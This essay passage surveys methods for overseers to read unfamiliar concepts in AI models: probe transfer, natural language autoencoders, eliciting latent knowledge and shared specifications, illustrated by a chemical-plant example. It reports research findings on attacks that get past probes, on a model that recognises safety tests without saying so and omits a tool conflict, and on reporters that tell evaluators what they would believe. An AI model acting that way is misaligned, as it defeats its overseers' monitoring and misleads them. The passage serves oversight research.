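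They also tried the opposite direction, with a new word for what Gemma itself rates as a good answer, trained on answers that Gemma had scored high and low. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. The second kind of request sometimes led to a refusal, which Gemma tends to rate poorly. The researchers learned something about Gemma's standards from this, but they didn't test whether other people could learn the concept from the word.

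### Words that work but mislead

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly on a newer Gemma model. They trained new words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, a new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples.

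They then asked the model what each word meant. To check its answers, they replaced each word in the prompt with the model's description and tested whether the effect was the same. Descriptions assembled from a dozen questions closed 83% of the gap on average, but the model's first synonym closed only 25%.

One word had been trained on single-sentence answers, and the model offered "lack" as a synonym for it. The researchers thought this was a mistake until they asked the model for "a lack answer", which cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*. A person who read "lack" as an explanation would misunderstand the concept, even though the word does make the model's answers shorter.

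Many of the other synonyms seem to reflect where training started. Each new word started with the embedding of an existing one. The word for short answers began as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". The word for answers that often use "like" began as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These closed at most 5% of the gap, so we can learn almost nothing from them about what the word had come to mean.

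The longer descriptions can mislead too. The one for wrong answers scored 127%, meaning it made the answers even more wrong than the training examples. But its instructions included replying with a random word or a string of random characters. Gibberish and plausible false answers both score as wrong, so the test doesn't show whether the description captures the kind of wrongness the word was trained on. An overseer who relied on the description might watch for gibberish and miss plausible falsehoods. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this work, adds that nobody yet knows when models can describe what they have learned.

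A later experiment by Hewitt and colleagues used a concept closer to an unfamiliar abstraction. They trained a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. When the prompt contained the word, 67% of the smaller model's answers met this standard, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. The smaller model learned to produce such answers on request, but the experiment did not teach any person why Gemini rates them as more probable.

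### What chess made easier

Schut and colleagues could treat AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers because chess has clear outcomes. AlphaZero beats the strongest opponents, so when it disagrees with a grandmaster, it is usually right. Where success is slow or hard to judge, as in economic policy, a strange recommendation might come from a new concept, a mistake or an attempt to mislead. Overseers who learned from the model's answers there might only learn to agree with it.

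Chess examples are also easy to check. A position contains everything relevant to the next move, and a player can test an idea by playing it out. The search provides rejected lines to compare with the chosen one, and the large record of grandmaster games shows at least roughly what people know. Texts that activate the same feature in a language model have none of these advantages, and they may have many things in common besides the concept.

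The learners were also exceptional. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they expected AlphaZero's ideas to be just within their reach, and chess players already train by solving puzzles. In a field where AI is much further ahead of people, even the best experts may be too far behind to learn from examples alone. If only a few experts can learn a concept, other overseers have to trust what those experts say about it. Teaching is also slow. The four champions studied 13 concepts between them, while the dictionary that Kim and colleagues built for five language models has 32,768 features.

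## What can overseers read in a model with unfamiliar abstractions?

Suppose a company uses an AI model to monitor a chemical plant. The model receives temperatures, pressures, valve positions and recordings of the pumps. It classifies the plant as unsafe although every gauge is in its normal range. The classification depends on a variable in the model's activations that combines small changes in several sensor readings. In past data, high values of this variable came before dangerous reactions. Engineers have no name for it, so we will call it u.

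The engineers have to decide whether to shut the plant down. They could try to learn u from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's concepts, but that takes time. They could instead reuse probes made for an older model, turn the activations into English, train the model to answer questions honestly, or build the next model so that its activations are easier to read. Each method relies on a different assumption about how the model's concepts relate to the engineers' concepts.

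### Reusing probes from an older model

Reusing a probe is easiest when the new model is derived from the old one. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. In the successors, the direction that separates unsafe from safe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Even so, the probes' AUROC never fell by more than 0.015, and it sometimes rose.

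A probe trained on one model family needs a translation to work on another. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved probes for trivia questions between a Llama and a Mistral model whose activations have the same length. Unchanged probes had an average AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing. Probes that used each activation's similarities to 300 anchors reached 0.94, close to the 0.97 of ordinary probes used on the model they were trained on.

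In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested all 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families. They fitted a rotation between each pair on 600 unlabelled sentences, then used it to transfer probes. Their best probes used the difference between the average activations of two classes. For detecting harmful requests and other properties of the prompt, these probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes.

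Probes for a model's behaviour transferred less well. The AUROC for predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user fell from 0.78 to 0.71. About a third of this drop occurred because the models gave in on different prompts, so the correct labels differed. The rest occurred because the direction itself transferred poorly.

More flexible maps matched the 600 sentences better than the rotation did, but the probes transferred through them were worse. A close fit on ordinary text is therefore poor evidence that a probe still works after transfer. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, a transferred direction can work only if both models encode the concept along directions that the map matches, and the map is fitted without any texts about the concept.

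A transferred probe can also work well on average but fail badly in some cases. Alpman and Altun chained two translations, as overseers might when carrying a probe through successive models. The median chain kept at least 95.7% of the performance of a direct transfer on every task, but the worst chain for harmful requests kept only 47%. In another test, an attacker had 20 queries to find an ending that would get a malicious prompt past the probe. The transferred probe still had an AUROC of 0.95, but with a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, it caught only half of the attacks, compared with 83% for the target model's own probe.

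In the chemical plant example, an average can hide a rare failure. Suppose the engineers test a reused "unsafe" probe on 1,000 past hazards, of which 980 were familiar and 20 came from u. If the probe separates every familiar hazard from normal operation but does no better than chance on the other 20, its AUROC is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99.

Probes for overheating, excess pressure and leaks cannot identify u, but they can help the engineers narrow down why the model judges the plant unsafe. If all the probes give low readings, the judgement probably comes from an unfamiliar hazard, a familiar hazard that the probes missed, or a mistake by the model.

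### Turning activations into English

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already labelled, but *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) need no labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes NLAs each built at the AI company Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone.

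If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the score is

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0.

Without preliminary training, the verbaliser produces nonsense. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read passages of text and list what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then trained the two together, rewarding the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, whether or not they were true, and penalising it for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.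 The final scores were 0.6 to 0.8.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, Russian appeared in the NLA descriptions well before the answer began, and even before the only obvious cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with answers in the original language.

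In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that answer, and a separate method for tracing the influence of features supported this account.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised safety tests without mentioning it. In a test where an AI could blackmail an engineer, one description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% in a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

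These figures are useful for comparing situations, but they don't estimate how strongly the model suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 positions from each response and counted the whole response if a single description mentioned a test. The measure rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that an internal state tracking only how artificial a prompt looked would have changed in the same way.

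In another experiment, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with NLAs but no access to the training data, and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

### False descriptions and missing content

The descriptions often contain false details. For a rhyme about a rabbit and a carrot, one description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred at neighbouring positions. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, because nobody can check claims about the model's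 reasoning as directly.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) presents several extensions to these autoencoders, including one that uses activations from more than one layer and position. The extensions reduced the number of false claims and improved results on auditing tasks. All the auditing results improve early in training, but long training can make some of them worse, so a better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a more useful description.

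The reconstruction score can also be high when a description leaves out the variable that matters. Suppose a layer of the plant model has three units, for temperature, pressure and u, whose activations have variances of 50, 48 and 2. A description that gives the temperature and pressure exactly but omits u explains 98% of the variance, even if the judgement "unsafe" depends entirely on u. Real NLAs leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and the score doesn't show what is missing.

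A verbaliser may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, which the model may be unable to name even when other methods can detect it. They call this concern speculative, and it did not seem to limit their audits. However, those audits looked for things that people can already name, such as a language, a test or a reward. Even the hidden motive was described in documents that the misbehaving model had been trained on. The audits therefore provide little evidence about how an NLA would describe u.

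An NLA could still help with u, because a concept without a name may have a useful description. A description such as "a slow change in pump noise, together with small delays in two valves" would give the engineers something to check. Because overseers don't have to choose a question in advance, an NLA can also point to a cause that nobody suspected, as it did with the Russian answers.

### What a good reconstruction proves

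Suppose the verbaliser writes "corrosion in the cooling pipes" whenever u is high. The reconstructor can learn to turn this phrase back into a high value of u, so the reconstruction is accurate. An engineer who reads the description inspects the pipes and finds them clean. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

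Some evidence suggests that identification is the easier task. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from a similar system that Chalnev developed independently. The system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better. Chalnev concluded that the high score mostly confirmed that the round trip worked, and did not show that the descriptions were good.

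Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that relies on exact wording. These tests would not detect the misuse of "corrosion", though, because a reconstructor that turns "corrosion" into a high u could well do the same with "rust".

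They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Opus 4.6 normally completed the rhyme about the carrot with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the activation influences the rhyme. But in the same test on the plant model, deleting "corrosion" might change "unsafe" to "safe" just because the reconstructor associates that word with u. The word would then affect the model's output while misleading the engineer, as "lack" did for short answers.

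The verbaliser may also add its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) warns that the verbaliser is itself a language model and can answer some questions without using the other model's internal state. In the plant, it might recognise that an activation is linked to danger and mention corrosion in its description because corrosion is a common cause of accidents.

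*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, which is to check separately whether each claim in a description is true of the activation. It also scores descriptions with a reconstructor that did not train alongside the verbaliser, and so had less chance to learn the verbaliser's private uses of words. For the plant, the most direct test would use cases where the pipes are corroded but u is low, and cases where the pipes are clean but u is high. The engineers could design this test only if they already suspected the confusion.

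Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractically expensive to describe every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Engineers who monitor a plant continuously would need some other signal to choose which activations to read.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

The engineers could avoid descriptions by training a reporter, like the one Christiano and colleagues imagined for the vault, to answer "Is the plant unsafe?"

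Training could again produce either a direct translator, which reports what the model's variables imply about danger, or a human simulator, which reports what an engineer looking at the gauges would believe.

| Case | What the model has inferred | What engineers believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Visible leak | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
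| Pressure gauge too high | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| High u, normal gauges | unsafe | safe | unsafe | safe |

Only the last case separates the two reporters, so training on thousands more leaks and pressure readings would not help to distinguish them. Adding cases like the last one would make things worse if the engineers labelled them "safe", because the human simulator would then fit the labels better than the direct translator does.

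The direct translator only has to connect u to its consequences, which the engineers understand, so it doesn't need a human word for u. This makes the translation easier, but if the translator answers only "unsafe", the engineers have no reason they can check.

### What the impossibility result proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this problem into mathematics. They call an answer *honest* if it is the one the AI considers most probable given what it observes. If Y is the variable in question and P describes the AI's beliefs, then the answer y is honest when

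P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every other answer y′

Their *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer that the evaluator would believe. It is the human simulator under a more general name, since the evaluator doesn't have to be a person.

Two theorems describe AIs that perform as well as possible under the training objective. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every such AI is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. The second theorem assumes that the training method has no preference between AIs that do equally well in training.

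The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty, but not how often training would go wrong. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, which could make either reporter more likely. The result also doesn't cover methods that choose between AIs by examining their activations, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback.

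The proof assumes that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. It therefore does not cover the mismatch between ontologies that worried Christiano and colleagues. In the plant, the result applies to questions about "unsafe", which both sides understand, but not to questions about u. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would mean when the question is about a variable that matches nothing in the AI's model of the world.

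The proof shows that honesty can fail even when nothing needs translating, so translating perfectly between the two ontologies would not guarantee honesty.

### What a linear translation would secure

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from the same human mistakes but ask whether we can still work out what people want if we know what they wrongly believed when they gave feedback.

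Let ξ be a full course of events and o what a person observes. The list λ(ξ) gives the true strength of each human concept in those events, and ε(o) gives the strengths that the person believes. The model has its own variables, λ̂(ξ), and uses them to represent the person's beliefs as ε̂(o). A *linear ontology translation* that also respects beliefs is a matrix Ψ for which

Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every ξ, and Ψε̂(o) = ε(o) for every o

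The same matrix must turn the model's account of events into the true human account, and the model's account of the person's beliefs into what the person believes.

Lang and Forré also need the observations to be varied enough, which they are if every λ̂(ξ) is a weighted sum of the lists ε̂(o). They assume that people value events by adding up the concepts present, each with its own weight. Ψ must exist, but nobody has to know it. Under these conditions, any weights on the model's variables that reproduce all of the person's feedback also give the right value to every course of events, including those the person would misjudge.

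Suppose the plant model's variables are (production, excess pressure, u), while the engineers think in terms of (production, danger). A suitable Ψ keeps production and adds excess pressure and u to get danger:

Ψ(p, e, u) = (p, e + u)

The engineers value production at +1 and danger at −10. They rate a normal run, (1, 0, 0), at 1 and a run with excess pressure, (1, 1, 0), at −9. These ratings fix the first two weights at 1 and −10. A run with a high u looks normal to them, so they also rate it at 1, and the model represents their belief as (1, 0, 0). The weight on u could then be anything. If it were positive, training would reward the hazard.

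We can now add a run in which a high u led to a visible fire. If the model represents the engineers' belief as (1, 0, 1), their rating of −9 implies a weight of −10 on u. The model can then value hidden cases correctly too, even though the engineers still have no name for u. But the model could also represent their belief as (1, 1, 0), which Ψ translates into the same amount of danger. In that case, we could not learn anything about the weight on u from the fire.

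Lang and Forré give a similar example about software. If an evaluator overlooks a security flaw, the inferred goal may reward such flaws. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator notices the flaw removes the ambiguity.

Lang and Forré's theorem would secure a correct training goal, but it would not explain u. Its conditions are also demanding, because the translation must be exact and the model must reproduce people's mistakes in its own variables. They suggest prompting a model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it, but they have not tested this and call it the most speculative part of their proposal. They take sparse autoencoders as a sign that a suitable Ψ may exist, but Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders can learn different features from the same layer, which weakens this evidence.

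### Agreeing on variables before training

Instead of searching for a translation afterwards, developers could require one from the start. Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, proposes that developers publish a specification before they train their models. It states where in a network the models will exchange activations, what those activations must mean, and what a receiving model must be able to do with them. One way to meet it is to add a term to the training loss:

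total loss = task loss + weight × anchor loss

The anchor loss is high when a fixed, public readout cannot recover the agreed labels from the exchanged activations.

Bagheri trained eight small networks to look up values in a list. He also trained four of them on shared labels for the activations he would later exchange. All eight did the lookup task perfectly. When he moved activations directly between networks, without a stitching layer, the four trained on shared labels still gave the right answer every time, while the other four were right 36% of the time.

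Another experiment is closer to the problem of u. The networks had to remember four independent factors, each with four possible values, but the specification covered only three. Those three transferred correctly 95% of the time. The fourth transferred correctly only 26% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and a probe trained on one network could not read it in another. Probes trained on each network separately recovered all four factors almost perfectly, so the networks had kept the unlisted information but each had stored it differently.

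Bagheri aims to let models exchange parts, but a specification written in human terms would also give overseers variables to read. For the plant, it might list temperature, pressure, leaks and overall danger, but it could not list u, because nobody knows about u yet. The engineers could also require the model's judgement of danger to depend only on the listed physical variables. They could then read every reason for the judgement, but the model would miss hazards that only u predicts.

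Someone also has to supply labels for every agreed variable, and a fixed list may discourage models from learning better ones. Compatibility can reduce performance. When Bagheri replaced a vision network's activations with those of a different kind of network, the score fell from 0.48 to 0.36 in one direction but rose from 0.39 to 0.47 in the other. His experiments used small networks and simple tasks. He leaves open how to write such a specification for large models with open-ended uses, and how much work it would take to maintain.

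### Two readings of the unsafe plant

On the optimistic reading, the engineers don't need to share the model's ontology to act sensibly. They check the old probes and find no familiar hazard that seems to explain the alarm. Pump noise recurs in NLA descriptions from several positions, so they compare recordings from safe and dangerous days. If u is a natural latent and the engineers' own model of the sensors meets the theorem's conditions, they already have the information that determines u. Once they can measure u, they can name it, train a probe for it and add it to the next model's specification. In the investigation of the Russian answers, researchers similarly started with a strange description and found a cause they could confirm without the NLA.

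In the pessimistic case, u is high one day and the model reports that the plant is safe. The old probes give low readings, a human simulator agrees with the gauges, and the specification does not include u. An NLA might mention u, but the engineers have no reason to examine that activation, and the description may also contain several false claims. Even if they notice the right claim, they may have no way to test it before the reaction starts.

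The evidence for the optimistic reading is strongest where the concept already has a name, the model raises an alarm and people have time to check its reasons. None of these experiments shows overseers recovering an important variable that nobody had named. Researchers could test whether overseers can do this by simulating a plant with a hazard that depends on a variable the researchers know but never describe in the training data. They would train a model to predict accidents, then give it to auditors without telling them about the variable. The auditors would succeed if they could predict which new plants were dangerous before the gauges showed it.
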